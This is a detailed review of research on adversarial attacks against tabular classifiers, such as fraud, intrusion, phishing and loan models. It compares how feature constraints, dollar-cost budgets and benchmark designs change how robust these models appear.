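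At ε = 0.3, FGSM moved records by an average distance of 0.63 on a dataset with five columns and 1.57 on one with 50. On Adult, it changed about five of the 14 original features, which is more than a third of them but 5% of the 105 columns. Levy and colleagues' case for counting changed features depends on counting original features and ignoring negligible changes. In the benchmark's full results, for example, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed 99.8% of Adult's columns for the small neural network, but the total distance rounds to zero.

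The outlier test uses the Mahalanobis distance of the altered record x̃ from the mean record μ:

√( (x̃ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x̃ − μ) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the columns vary together. An unusual combination of values therefore counts as distant even if each value is common. The one-hot columns of a feature always add up to 1, so Σ has no exact inverse, and the result depends on how the software handles this. On Adult, the test flagged 16% of the records that the Carlini–Wagner attack had hardly moved.

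The benchmark rescales the four measures to run from 0 to 1 and combines them in a harmonic mean, where lower is better. By this score, DeepFool most consistently combined a high success rate with small changes. But one very low value can pull a harmonic mean down whatever the other three are. Against logistic regression on the breast cancer dataset, FGSM changed nearly every column and turned every record into an outlier, yet it scored 0.057. DeepFool had a worse score, 0.074, on the speech dataset phoneme, although it changed 71% of the columns and only 24% of the records were outliers. FGSM's score was better because its sensitivity was 0.07. That figure is inconsistent with the definition of sensitivity, because the standard deviation of a column scaled from 0 to 1 is at most 0.5, so an ℓ2 distance of 1.49 implies a sensitivity of at least 3.

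### Invalid categories in network data

An attack that ignores how a table codes its categories can distort them far more than a budget of 0.3 allows. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* tested a boosted-tree model that detects network intrusions from the protocol, the connection state and two numeric features. HopSkipJumpAttack changed 81.8% of the predictions on 1,000 records. The one-hot columns for the connection state should have contained 1,000 ones and zeros elsewhere. After the attack, they had more than 8,000 nonzero entries, with values as high as 247,739.

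A constrained version, which rounded whole-number fields after the attack and kept only the strongest category, changed 42.9% of the predictions. Connection states absent from the original sample appeared in the altered one, so records that are individually valid can still look unusual as a set.

The drop from 81.8% to 42.9% probably occurred because the repaired version of HopSkipJumpAttack searched without the constraints and applied them only at the end. A2PM, an attack designed for tables, changed 89.2% of the predictions while respecting the same constraints, so the drop does not mean that requiring valid examples halves an attacker's chances.

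The study also proposes a distance for mixed features, which adds the straight-line distance for scaled numeric features to the number of one-hot columns that differ. Examples count in full up to a threshold:

threshold = 2C + the sum of the numeric features' medians, ignoring signs

C is the number of categorical features. Switching a category changes two columns, so replacing both the protocol and the connection state gives a distance of 4. The threshold was about 4.03, so no combination of categories, however odd, could exceed it without a numeric change as well. The threshold depends on the number of categories and how the numbers are scaled, so distances can't be compared directly across datasets.

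Examples beyond the threshold count for less. The unconstrained attack had a typical distance of 147, which reduced its weight to about 0.0014 and its adjusted success rate to 0.12%. This weighting removes the impossible records from the result, but it also makes the model look safe. On a robustness scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 13 in the worst case with the constrained attacks and A2PM, and 73 with the unconstrained attacks. An evaluator who used only the unconstrained attacks and discounted the invalid results would have missed the valid attacks that work. The study covers one model and four features, so the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere.

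### Replacing distance with dollars

Is a change from $200 to $201 imperceptible, or one from an Android phone to an iPhone? Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that such questions have no clear answer and often don't matter. A fraudster who can profitably change a payment from $200 to $2,000 is a threat even if the change is obvious. They therefore limit the attacker by money. A cost-bounded attacker can make any feasible change from x to x′ that satisfies

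c(x, x′) ≤ ε

where c is the cost and ε is now a budget in dollars. The cost of changing several features is the sum of the individual costs. A utility-bounded attacker instead compares the cost with the gain g from a successful attack, and goes ahead only if

u = g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

where u is the utility, or profit, and τ is the smallest profit the attacker will accept.

For a dataset of card payments, Kireev and colleagues put the cost of changing the device type at $0.10, the email domain at $0.20 and the card type at $20. Suppose a fraudulent payment of $15 gets through if the fraudster changes the device type and the email domain. The fraudster spends $0.30 and makes a profit of $14.70. If the fraudster also has to change the card type, the cost rises to $20.30 and the fraudster loses $5.30. For a payment of $200, the same three changes leave a profit of $179.70. One-hot coding would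 give all three changes the same distance, although changing the card type costs 200 times as much as changing the device type.

Costs can also replace a strict division between mutable and immutable features. The loan example treats the credit bureau score as immutable, but Kireev and colleagues let the attacker pay people with excellent credit to share it. On a scale from 0 to 1, raising the score from x to x′ costs

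$10,000 × log₂( (1 − x) / (1 − x′) )

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs $10,000, as does going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large.

The attack changes one feature at a time and picks the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. The table gives the attack's success rate on records the models had classified correctly, averaged over logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet (a neural network for tabular data).

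| Attacker's limit | Card payments | Twitter bot accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Lower fixed budget | 45% ($10) | 80% ($1,000) |
| Higher fixed budget | 57% ($30) | 85% ($10,000) |
| Must at least break even | 56% | 22% |
| No limit | 68% | 87% |

The Twitter models look more vulnerable than the payment models when the attack has no limit, but much less vulnerable when it must earn back its cost. The ranking of the two datasets therefore depends on what the evaluator assumes about the attacker's aims.

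Those aims also affect training. Kireev and colleagues adapted adversarial training to both kinds of attacker, using an approximation that lets the simulated attacker make part of a category switch for part of its price. On the payment data, training with the same dollar budget for every record also helped against attackers who seek a profit. That benefit did not carry over to Home Credit's loan data, where the same approach did little against them and at one setting even increased their profit. Training with larger budgets for records that offered larger gains protected against both kinds of attacker on both datasets.

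They also measured the defence that Levy and colleagues had not tested, which is to ignore every feature that an attacker can change. Accuracy barely fell on the Twitter data, from 77.5% to 77.3%, but it fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on the payments. On the loans it fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, which is little better than the 50% that guessing gives.

The main objection to this approach is that someone has to guess the costs. Kireev and colleagues took some from prices on illegal online markets and made up others for illustration, such as $1,000 for a forged diploma. For the Twitter accounts, they used the number of followers as the gain, in effect valuing each follower at one dollar. The 22% in the table depends on that choice. They acknowledge that their defences rely on strong assumptions about the attacker's costs, budget and gains. A defender does not need exact costs, because a model that withstands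 an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. But an estimate that is much too low can make the defender give up accuracy for no benefit.

Dollars are a common unit, unlike ℓp distances on differently scaled columns, but a success rate at $10 is comparable between two datasets only if the researchers priced similar features in similar ways. Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change three features of a payment and 28 of a loan application. They also avoided features that depend on one another, so their prices do not account for the work of keeping an instalment consistent with a reduced loan.

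## Network traffic and phishing: do rules between features protect?

Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on one another, but such dependencies might make attacks much harder, because an attacker who changes one feature may have to change others to match. Two papers with the same first author, Ryan Sheatsley, tested this idea and reached opposite conclusions. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues attacked models that detect malicious network traffic. Their attacks obeyed the rules of network traffic and still succeeded more than 95% of the time, about as often as attacks on images. The researchers concluded that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust.

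A year later, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* that up to 82% of the adversarial examples from PGD broke the rules of the data, and that enforcing those rules restored up to 34% of a model's accuracy. They concluded that constrained domains are more robust than images. Both papers use NSL-KDD, a standard collection of network connections that dates to 1999, so the choice of dataset alone cannot explain the disagreement.

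### 2020: rules built around the protocol

Each record in NSL-KDD describes one connection, including its protocol, its service, the number of bytes sent and the share of recent connections that failed. The protocol is the basic method of sending data (TCP, UDP or ICMP). The service is what the connection is for, such as remote login or chat.

In 2020, the researchers picked the protocol by hand as the "primary feature", a feature whose value limits the values of others. They took the limits from the training data, so a TCP connection may have only the services and flags that occur with TCP at least once in that data. TCP allowed 112 columns of the coded table, UDP 27 and ICMP 29.

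Their attack changes one feature at a time, choosing the one that moves the record furthest towards the class "benign" while following the rules between features. For example, when it switches a UDP connection from TFTP, a file transfer service, to FTP, which occurs only with TCP, it also changes the protocol to TCP and sets to zero all features that TCP does not allow. From then on, it makes only changes that are compatible with TCP.

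They also tested a universal perturbation, which is one fixed change applied to every record. For each dataset it altered about 4% of the columns or pixels. The journal version, by Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, appeared in January 2022 as *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* and reports these success rates for five networks per dataset:

| Dataset | Rules enforced | Separate attack on each record | One fixed change |
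|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | yes | 99–100% | 100% |
| UNSW-NB15 (newer network traffic) | yes | 100% | 88–100% |
| MNIST | none | 99–100% | 24–42% |
| German traffic signs | none | 94–99% | 27–44% |

The last column shows that the network models were far more fragile than the image models, despite the rules between features. One reason is that some values occur almost only in harmless traffic. The attack on NSL-KDD nearly always set the service to IRC, a chat system, and raised a count of accessed files, because both are typical of harmless connections.

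These success rates cover only the malicious records that the network detected before they were altered. One NSL-KDD network classified 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious records in the test data as benign without any alteration, so the attack's success rate against it covers only the other 3,884.

The rules are also weak because they tie each feature to the protocol but not to other features. For example, they allow a "rejected" flag together with a positive byte count because each occurs with TCP, even though a TCP connection that the other side rejected cannot have carried any data. The text describes changes of service under the same protocol as switches, but the published algorithm has no explicit step that turns off the old service when the attack turns on a new one.

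A more basic problem is that an altered attack may no longer do harm. For example, a flood of traffic meant to overload a server might not work as a chat session. The researchers could not check this, so they asked whether an attacker could succeed without changing whichever features make the attack harmful. They took 317 malicious records that the network classified most confidently and allowed changes to only a random subset of the 41 features. The success rate began to fall when about 12 features could be changed, and it was slightly below 50% with five.

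This test probably understates the danger in one respect, because it used confidently classified records, which should be harder to attack. But 50% is an average over many random subsets of features, and the features a real attacker controls are not random. The success rate for a particular set of five may be close to 0% or close to 100%.

### 2021: Valiant's algorithm

For the second paper, the researchers used Leslie Valiant's 1984 algorithm rather than choosing a primary feature. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a given form and deletes each rule that a real record contradicts.

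Their small example has two protocols, TCP and UDP, and three services. SSH (remote login) runs only over TCP, NTP (clock setting) only over UDP, and DNS (address lookup) over either. Each possible rule has the form "the protocol is P, or the service is in the set S". There are two choices for P and six for S, since S must contain at least one service but not all three, which makes 12 rules. The data consist of four records:

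| Record | Rules that it contradicts and that were still in the list | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| TCP, SSH | UDP or {DNS}; UDP or {NTP}; UDP or {DNS, NTP} | 9 |
| TCP, DNS | UDP or {SSH}; UDP or {SSH, NTP} | 7 |
| UDP, DNS | TCP or {SSH}; TCP or {NTP}; TCP or {SSH, NTP} | 4 |
| UDP, NTP | TCP or {DNS}; TCP or {SSH, DNS} | 2 |

The two surviving rules are "TCP, or {DNS, NTP}", which forbids SSH over UDP, and "UDP, or {SSH, DNS}", which forbids NTP over TCP. These are exactly the constraints the algorithm should learn.

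The learned rules depend on which records are in the data. Without the third record, a DNS lookup over UDP, the rule "TCP or {NTP}" would survive and wrongly forbid such lookups. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from the training records alone in real datasets, 1.7% of the NSL-KDD test records and 0.45% of the test records in a phishing dataset broke at least one rule. Each dataset's test records came from the same collection as its training records. Rules learned at one company could reject even more legitimate traffic at another, where people use different services.

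### Sound and complete rule sets

A rule set is sound if every record it accepts is valid, and complete if it accepts every valid record. Either property is easy to achieve alone. An empty rule set is complete because it accepts everything, and a rule set that rejects everything is sound. The two rules in the example are both sound and complete, but only because the four records include every valid combination.

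Learning rules from real data involves a trade-off over how strict the rules should be, which the researchers control through k, the number of values that a rule may list for each feature. In their example, two features have four values each, which gives 16 possible records, and the data contain four of them. With k = 1 the learned rules accept seven records, with k = 2 they accept five, and with k = 3 they accept only the four in the data. The strictest rules have therefore memorised the data, and an attacker who obeyed them could only submit copies of known records.

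The researchers chose k = 1 for their experiments, which gives the attacker the most freedom. This makes the protection they found more impressive, but the rules they tested differ greatly from those in the example. With k = 1, S can contain only one service, and the example's four records contradict all six rules of that form, so the algorithm would learn no rules and would accept SSH over UDP as valid. The researchers could not have tested this combination anyway, because they kept neither the protocol nor the service as a feature.

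A rule with k = 1 lists one value, or one range of values, for every feature, and a record obeys the rule if it matches on at least one feature. Even such loose rules, in combination, captured some real dependencies. For example, the researchers confirmed that the learned rules forbid a rejected connection from carrying data.

In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) measured how many invalid records such rules let through. They used the same form of Valiant's algorithm on a bank marketing dataset for which four true rules were already known. One is that a client the bank has never contacted before must have "unknown" as the outcome of the previous campaign. The learned rules accepted 99.1% of genuine test records but caught only 7.9% of the violations when the researchers broke one of the four known rules.

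A different method, which looks for combinations of values that almost never occur, produced rules that caught 75.1% of the violations but also rejected 11.7% of the genuine records.

### Repairing an invalid record

In 2021, the researchers first ran PGD without the learned rules. They did require categorical features to take whole categories, and they kept each feature within the range observed for the record's true class so that an altered attack would still resemble its original type. They then tried to repair every result that broke a rule.

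The repair starts by counting, for each feature, how many rules its current value satisfies. It releases the features with the lowest counts, up to 20% of the total, which is two of the 10 or 11 features in each dataset. All other features keep their values from PGD. A solver called DPLL then tries values for the released features, going back a step whenever it reaches a contradiction, until it finds a valid record or has no values left to try.

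The solver repairs records without using the classifier, so a repair can undo the attack. Suppose PGD has changed a connection from TCP and SSH to UDP and SSH, and the model misclassifies it because it associates UDP with harmless traffic. The solver can make the record valid by changing the service to DNS, which may still cause a misclassification, or by changing the protocol back to TCP, which restores the original record. In the loan example, repair does not undo the attack because it changes only the instalment, which the classifier does not use.

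On both datasets, at least 60% of PGD's examples broke the rules once the attack took more than ten steps. About 40% of the phishing examples could not be repaired.

The researchers also designed a sparse attack, which changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, and nearly all repairs succeeded. The template form of the rules helps explain this. An unaltered record matches every template somewhere, so changing one feature breaks only the rules that the record satisfied through that feature alone. PGD changes many features at once, so it can remove every match.

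### Why the two papers disagree

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Data with rules | NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 | NSL-KDD, phishing websites |
| Features | all 41 of NSL-KDD, all 48 of UNSW-NB15 | 11 of 41, 10 of 48 |
| Rules | limits set by the protocol | any combination of features |
| Main attack | few features, aims for "benign" | PGD, aims for any wrong class |
| Enforcement | during the search | repair afterwards |
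| Result that breaks a rule after repair | does not arise | counts as correctly classified |

The last row matters most. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of adversarial examples that the model classifies correctly, and they counted every unrepairable example as correct. This is reasonable for describing one attack, because a system that checks its inputs would discard those examples. But PGD's failure to find a valid adversarial example doesn't show that none exists, so the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

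Ben-Tov and colleagues' summary of the 2021 phishing results shows how much this counting matters. After repair, 60% of the PGD examples satisfied the rules, and 60% both satisfied the rules and fooled the model. On these figures, every valid example fooled the model, and the remaining 40% accuracy came entirely from examples the solver could not repair.

But counting explains only part of the result. With fewer PGD steps, the solver repaired most examples, but the model then classified many of them correctly, so the repair undid the attack. The sparse attack's repaired examples were all valid, but the attack still fooled the model only 60% of the time. Either the repair undid the attack on some of these examples, or the attack was too weak to begin with.

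The 2020 attack avoids this problem because it adjusts the record to the rules before choosing each further change, so it can make up for any harm the adjustment did. In preliminary experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues tried enforcing the 2021 rules during the search. They report that in some cases the valid records formed "archipelagos", small islands that the attack could not escape.

Part of that difficulty may come from moving in small steps. If DNS did not exist, an attack that changed one field at a time could not get from SSH over TCP to NTP over UDP, because SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP are both invalid. But a real attacker submits only the final record and can change both fields at once, much as the 2020 attack changes the protocol along with the service. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) also learns rules from data and enforces them during the search, and reports strong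 gains over earlier methods. An experiment on a single fraud-detection model compares filtering with enforcement more directly.

The researchers also cut NSL-KDD to 11 features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features. This lowered clean accuracy from 77% to 70%. They dropped features including the service and the count of accessed files, which the 2020 attack had changed in nearly every record. The 2021 result therefore does not show that rules would have stopped the 2020 attack, because changing those two features cannot affect the 2021 model.

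### A stronger attack under the same rules

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the 2021 conclusion directly. They trained a network on the same ten phishing features, learned rules with the same algorithm, and compared several attacks. They wrote their own version of the 2021 PGD attack because the original code was not public.

| Attack | Valid and misclassified before repair | Valid after repair | Valid and misclassified after repair |
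|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, following the 2021 paper | 2.8% | 89.4% | 32.4% |
| PGD, tuned | 3.3% | 100% | 67.1% |
| CaFA | 77.7% | 100% | 87.6% |

CaFA adapts PGD to tabular data. It scales each step to the column's range, rounds integer features and replaces one category with another. It then returns the features that contribute least to the attack to their original values, and its repair step lets as few features as possible change. Numeric features can move by at most a thirtieth of their range, so large numeric changes do not explain the high success rate.

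The rules and the model are the same in every row, yet attack success ranges from 32.4% to 87.6%. This is strong evidence that the low success of repaired PGD is due more to PGD and the repair than to protection from the rules. The 60% in the original paper is harder to compare, because that model was a much smaller network. The success rates also include pages that the model misclassifies without an attack, about 5% of the total.

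But "valid" here means only that a record obeys the learned rules, which miss many real dependencies. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore collected 11 real phishing pages that their model detected and tried to edit the web addresses and page code by hand, following the attack's instructions. With the best version of the attack, they got six of the 11 pages (about 55%) past the model without visibly changing them.

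That version limited only the number of changed features. Adding learned rules, even the better kind, did not help because the rules had missed subtle dependencies, such as those between different proportions of links. Eleven pages are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that real pages can evade detection and that a success rate measured on feature values can be too high.

### Fewer attacks or fewer vulnerable inputs?

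The best argument for the 2020 conclusion is that one valid adversarial example proves an input vulnerable. The researchers found one for nearly every record they attacked, under rules they enforced throughout. If the rules were adequate, those records are vulnerable even if later PGD attacks fail.

Their rules may not have been adequate, though, and nobody sent the altered traffic over a network. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest in the journal version that attackers could use commercial traffic generators to turn altered features back into real connections, but did not try it. The result also applies mainly to neural networks. The examples made for individual records fooled decision trees trained on the same two network datasets only 8–41% of the time.

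The rules in the 2021 study excluded most of what PGD produced even though they were very permissive, which supports the study's conclusion. The 7.9% detection rate on the bank data suggests that true rules would exclude more. The learned rules could also serve as a filter that needs little computation. On NSL-KDD they would flag under 2% of ordinary test records while catching most PGD examples, at least until attackers switched to a sparse attack.

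Attacks that ignore the rules between features can therefore make a model seem much more vulnerable than it is, and researchers still use them. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) runs five such attacks on phishing and UNSW-NB15 data. It acknowledges that some of the altered records could describe traffic that no real connection would produce, since the number of packets limits the possible ratio of bytes to packets.

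The two conclusions are about different quantities. An input is vulnerable if it has at least one feasible adversarial example within the budget. Rules between features can only remove candidate adversarial examples, so they never make more inputs vulnerable, whatever the dataset. How many inputs they protect depends on how the removed candidates are spread across inputs.

The share of invalid adversarial examples, 82% in the 2021 paper, does not measure how many phishing pages the rules protect. Suppose that each of 100 pages has 1,000 adversarial examples within the budget, and that the rules exclude 82% of the total. If they exclude 820 for every page, all 100 pages are still vulnerable. If they exclude all 1,000 for 82 pages and none for the rest, only 18 pages are.

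The evidence suggests that rules between features leave fewer valid attacks, but not that they leave few vulnerable inputs. For the phishing data, the results of CaFA and of the sparse attack suggest that many inputs remain vulnerable. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) summarises the research on network traffic in similar terms: constraints limit the permissible changes, but evasion remains achievable in practice.

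Even the 2020 researchers expected that constraints might protect models in other domains, such as malware, where it is hard to change a program without breaking it. How well rules protect a model probably depends largely on what they connect. The rule that ties a loan's instalment to its amount hardly hinders an attacker, because the applicant fills in both fields. If a rule instead tied the stated income to a tax record that the applicant cannot alter, the attacker could not change the stated income at all. Counting the rules in a new dataset, or the share of PGD examples that break them, would not show whether an attacker can change both of the values that a rule connects.

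## Five tabular datasets under one attack

The studies of network traffic and phishing each used a different attack, which makes the datasets hard to compare. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran the same attack on five datasets, covering botnet traffic, consumer loans, malware, phishing addresses and intensive care patients. Their benchmark, TabularBench, includes more than 200 trained neural networks. They had developed the attack, called Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), in a separate paper. It accounts for the rules between features throughout the search, whereas the 2021 phishing study repaired invalid records at the end.

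### Turning a rule into a penalty

A gradient attack can only follow a rule that it can express as a number. The researchers therefore translate each rule into a penalty, which is zero for a record that obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* gives an example from loan data, where the term must be 36 or 60 months and the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts. The penalty is

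min( |term − 36|, |term − 60| ) + max( 0, open accounts − total accounts )

The "or" in the rule becomes a minimum because one permitted term is enough, and the "and" becomes a sum because the record has to satisfy both parts.

The invented loan application has a term of 36 months and six open accounts out of 14, so its penalty is zero. If an attack changes the term to 41 months and the open accounts to 15, the penalty is min(5, 19) + 1 = 6. The attack looks for the record with the highest value of

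L − the sum of all penalties

where L is the model's loss, as in PGD. A change that fools the model but breaks a rule badly therefore scores worse than a slightly less effective change that breaks none.

For an equation, such as the rule for the monthly instalment, the penalty is the difference between the two sides. Small steps rarely make that difference exactly zero, so the attack also repairs the record after each step. If the loan amount has fallen to $9,600, the repair sets the instalment to $310. The repair works only if one side of the equation is a single feature.

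Penalties can also keep an attack from finding a change that would work. Suppose that a term of 60 months would fool the model and that the budget allows it. The penalty rises by 1 for each month above 36, reaches 12 at 48 months, and then falls. An attack that moves in small steps may never get past 48, but one that tries 60 directly avoids the problem.

### Why CAA combines two attacks

CAA starts with CAPGD, a version of PGD that uses these penalties and repairs. CAPGD begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and blends each new step with the direction of the previous one. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, in case all the records near the original are invalid.

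CPGD, an older attack, used the same kind of penalties as CAPGD but shrank its steps on a fixed schedule. It left all five networks for the loan data at their clean accuracy, while CAPGD cut the accuracy of one of them from 68.3% to 0.2%. Someone who had tested only with CPGD would have concluded that the loan models were robust.

If CAPGD fails on a record, CAA runs MOEVA, a genetic search that needs no gradient. MOEVA keeps a population of altered versions of the record and combines and mutates them to produce 100 new ones in each generation. It then keeps about 200 versions, selecting for a low probability of the correct class, a small distance from the original, and a low penalty. MOEVA can change a feature by any amount in one step, so it can jump from 36 months to 60.

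CAA combines CAPGD and MOEVA mainly to save time. It runs MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD has failed. Attacking TabNet on the loan data took four seconds with CAPGD, 68 with MOEVA and 23 with CAA. But each attack also succeeds on some records where the other fails. In a comparison with a third attack, CAPGD was the only one to succeed on 477 records, and MOEVA was the only one to succeed on 953.

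### TabTransformer on all five datasets

Simonetto and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for every dataset. In each one, they attacked only records from one class: botnet connections, loans that were not repaid, malware, phishing addresses and patients who died. Clean and robust accuracy therefore refer only to that class. They counted an attack as a failure if it produced an invalid record.

TabTransformer, one of the five kinds of network, shows how widely the results vary.

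| Dataset | Features | Rules between features | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (CTU) | 756 | 360 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Loans (LCLD) | 28 | 9 | 69.5% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| Malware | 24,222 | 7 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Phishing (URL) | 63 | 14 | 93.6% | 8.9% | 56.7% |
| Intensive care (WiDS) | 186 | 31 | 75.5% | 45.9% | 65.1% |

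Clean accuracy is nearly the same on the botnet and phishing data, but robust accuracy differs by 86 points. The number of rules does not explain how the datasets rank, since the malware data have the fewest rules but the second-highest robust accuracy. However, each malware rule involves a large share of the 24,222 features, while a typical phishing rule only requires the host name to be no longer than the whole address.

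The number of features fits the results better. TabTransformer was least robust on the two datasets with the fewest features and most robust on the two with the most. The theory of high-dimensional data suggests the opposite, but the result would make sense if the attack's 100 generations are too few to search hundreds or thousands of features. The pattern does not hold for every network. TabNet's robust accuracy was 97.0% on the malware data but 0.0% on the botnet data.

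Adversarial training with PGD nearly closed the gap between clean and robust accuracy on the loan data but left a gap of 37 points on the phishing data. But for VIME, a network that first learns to fill in hidden values, adversarial training raised robust accuracy on the loan data only from 2.4% to 10.4%, while raising it from 40.8% to 94.0% on the botnet data. A lender could not have predicted how much adversarial training would help its own model from results on another dataset or another network.

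Ordinary test results would not have helped in choosing a robust network either. On the loan data, each of the five networks rated a defaulter as riskier than a reliable borrower in 71% to 72% of pairs, but their robust accuracies ranged from 0.0% to 53.6%. STG had the highest robust accuracy. It learns to switch off unneeded features, which may leave an attacker fewer useful features to change, but the benchmark does not test this explanation.

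### Robust, or hard to attack?

The botnet results in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* show that high robust accuracy can be misleading. RLN, the fifth network, learns a separate regularization strength for each weight.

| Network on botnet data | Clean accuracy | CAPGD alone | CAA, 100 generations | CAA, 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
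| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The gradient attack fooled none of the five networks on any record. An evaluator who used only that attack would have reported that all five were perfectly robust and that botnet data are far safer than loan data. Adding the genetic search reduced TabNet's robust accuracy to zero. RLN still looked robust after 100 generations of the search, but its robust accuracy also fell to zero when the search ran ten times as long.

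To find out what had stopped CAPGD, the researchers enforced only some of the 360 rules at a time. One rule, which involves 90 features, requires two sums to be equal because both give the total number of packets sent. With only that rule enforced, all five networks kept their clean accuracy. The repair step cannot fix a violation of this rule because neither side of the equation is a single feature, and small gradient steps are unlikely to make two long sums match exactly. With only the 34 rules that limit a packet to 1,500 bytes, CAPGD reduced VIME's accuracy to 0.0% and TabNet's to 31.4%.

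The packet rule blocked an attack but did not protect TabNet's inputs, because CAA found valid adversarial examples for all of them with every rule enforced.

TabTransformer and STG might be robust. An attacker cannot change 324 of the 756 botnet features, and a network that relies mostly on those would be hard to fool. Even with a budget ten times as large, CAA lowered TabTransformer's accuracy only to 86.5% and did not lower STG's. But RLN would have seemed just as safe to someone who ran only the default search, so a failed search is not enough to show that a network is robust.

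Simonetto and colleagues call all their malware networks "completely robust", with or without adversarial training, and leave them out of most later experiments. These networks do have high robustness figures under the default search, but that search had to cover 32 times as many features as on the botnet data, where it missed nearly all of RLN's weaknesses. The malware result is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the similar percentages suggest.

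Even on the loan data, where attacks succeed easily, some figures are clearly too high. STG's robust accuracy under CAA was 38.5% with a budget of 1 and 48.9% with a budget of 5, but true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. TabTransformer's figure also rose, from 7.9% to 10.5%, when MOEVA ran for 1,000 generations instead of 100. The researchers attribute this to MOEVA discarding successful examples for others that scored better on one of its three objectives. With a population ten times as large, MOEVA's success rate rose steadily, but the search took 3.4 times as long.

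Tree ensembles had the same problem. MOEVA can attack them directly, and it lowered a random forest's accuracy on the loan data from 64.3% to 22.3%. But examples made to fool one of the neural networks lowered the same forest's accuracy to 5.3%, so most of the loans that withstood the direct attack were still vulnerable. On the phishing data, the direct attack was stronger, lowering accuracy to 52.7%, compared with 72.4% for the transferred examples.

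### Attacks that ignore the rules

Simonetto and colleagues also tested each network with a version of the attack that ignores the rules between features. They count invalid records as failed attacks, so this amounts to attacking first and filtering out invalid records afterwards. The two versions gave very different results for the phishing networks.

| Network on phishing data | Clean accuracy | Attack ignores the rules | Attack follows the rules |
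|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% |

Someone who chose a network by the third column would pick RLN or TabTransformer, the two least robust in the last column. On the loan data, the attack that ignored the rules was useless for choosing a network because it left every one at its clean accuracy, including RLN, which has a robust accuracy of 0.0% when the attack follows the rules.

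With the network traffic, ignoring the rules risked making a model look too vulnerable. Here it makes models look much safer than they are, because the researchers discard invalid records, and an attack that doesn't enforce the rules rarely produces a valid one.

The researchers conclude that robustness under the two attacks is unrelated for networks without adversarial training, but their correlations vary by dataset. The correlation across networks was 0.15 for the loan data and a moderate 0.62 for intensive care. After adversarial training, these rose to 0.76 and 0.91, probably partly because most of these networks withstand both attacks, so their accuracy under each stays close to clean accuracy. The attack that needs less computation may then be good enough for ranking adversarially trained networks, but an evaluator would have to run the better one to know that.

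### Augmented data and the class nobody attacked

The best image models in RobustBench use large amounts of synthetic data, so Simonetto and colleagues tried the same approach on tables. Five of their six methods train a generator to imitate the real records, and the team used each generator to produce 100 times as many records as the original table. The sixth, Cutmix, replaces half of one record's features with those of another record from the same class. This can easily break a rule, for example by combining one applicant's loan amount with another's instalment.

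No method was best for every combination of network and dataset. Cutmix, the simplest, was best most often, in seven of the 20. Combined with adversarial training, it raised VIME's robust accuracy on the loan data from 10.4% to 52.9%, but lowered STG's on the phishing data from 90.0% to 42.7%. CTGAN, one of the generators, helped TabTransformer on the loan, phishing and intensive care data. It also helped RLN on the phishing data (from 56.2% to 62.5%), but hurt it on the loan data (from 63.0% to 54.3%).

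Robust accuracy covers only the attacked class, so these figures need a further check. A model that predicts death for every intensive care patient scores 100%, and no attack can change its answer. Several networks in the benchmark do almost exactly this. With adversarial training and CTGAN data, RLN, TabNet and VIME all reach 100% robust accuracy on intensive care, but they classify only 9% of all patients correctly, roughly the share who died. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* lists these scores among its results for defences without mentioning the problem. Simonetto and colleagues do identify such collapsed networks and leave them out of their main comparisons.

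Less extreme cases remain in the comparisons. Adversarial training raised TabNet's robust accuracy on phishing from 11.0% to 91.8%, the highest of the five networks, but the published precision and recall imply that it also flags about 59% of legitimate addresses. The same calculation for VIME on the loan data separates two kinds of improvement:

| Training of VIME on loans | Defaulters caught, no attack | Defaulters caught under attack | Reliable borrowers flagged |
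|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.0% | 2.4% | 36% |
| Adversarial | 65.5% | 10.4% | 35% |
| Adversarial, with Cutmix | 57.0% | 52.9% | 29% |
| Adversarial, with CTGAN | 78.9% | 76.8% | 53% |

CTGAN gives the best robust accuracy, but the network wrongly flags as defaulters more than half of the borrowers who would repay. Some of its robustness probably comes from a greater tendency to flag any borrower. With Cutmix, the network flags fewer of the borrowers who would repay than before, so this tendency can't explain the gain in robustness. However, the network misses more defaulters when there is no attack.

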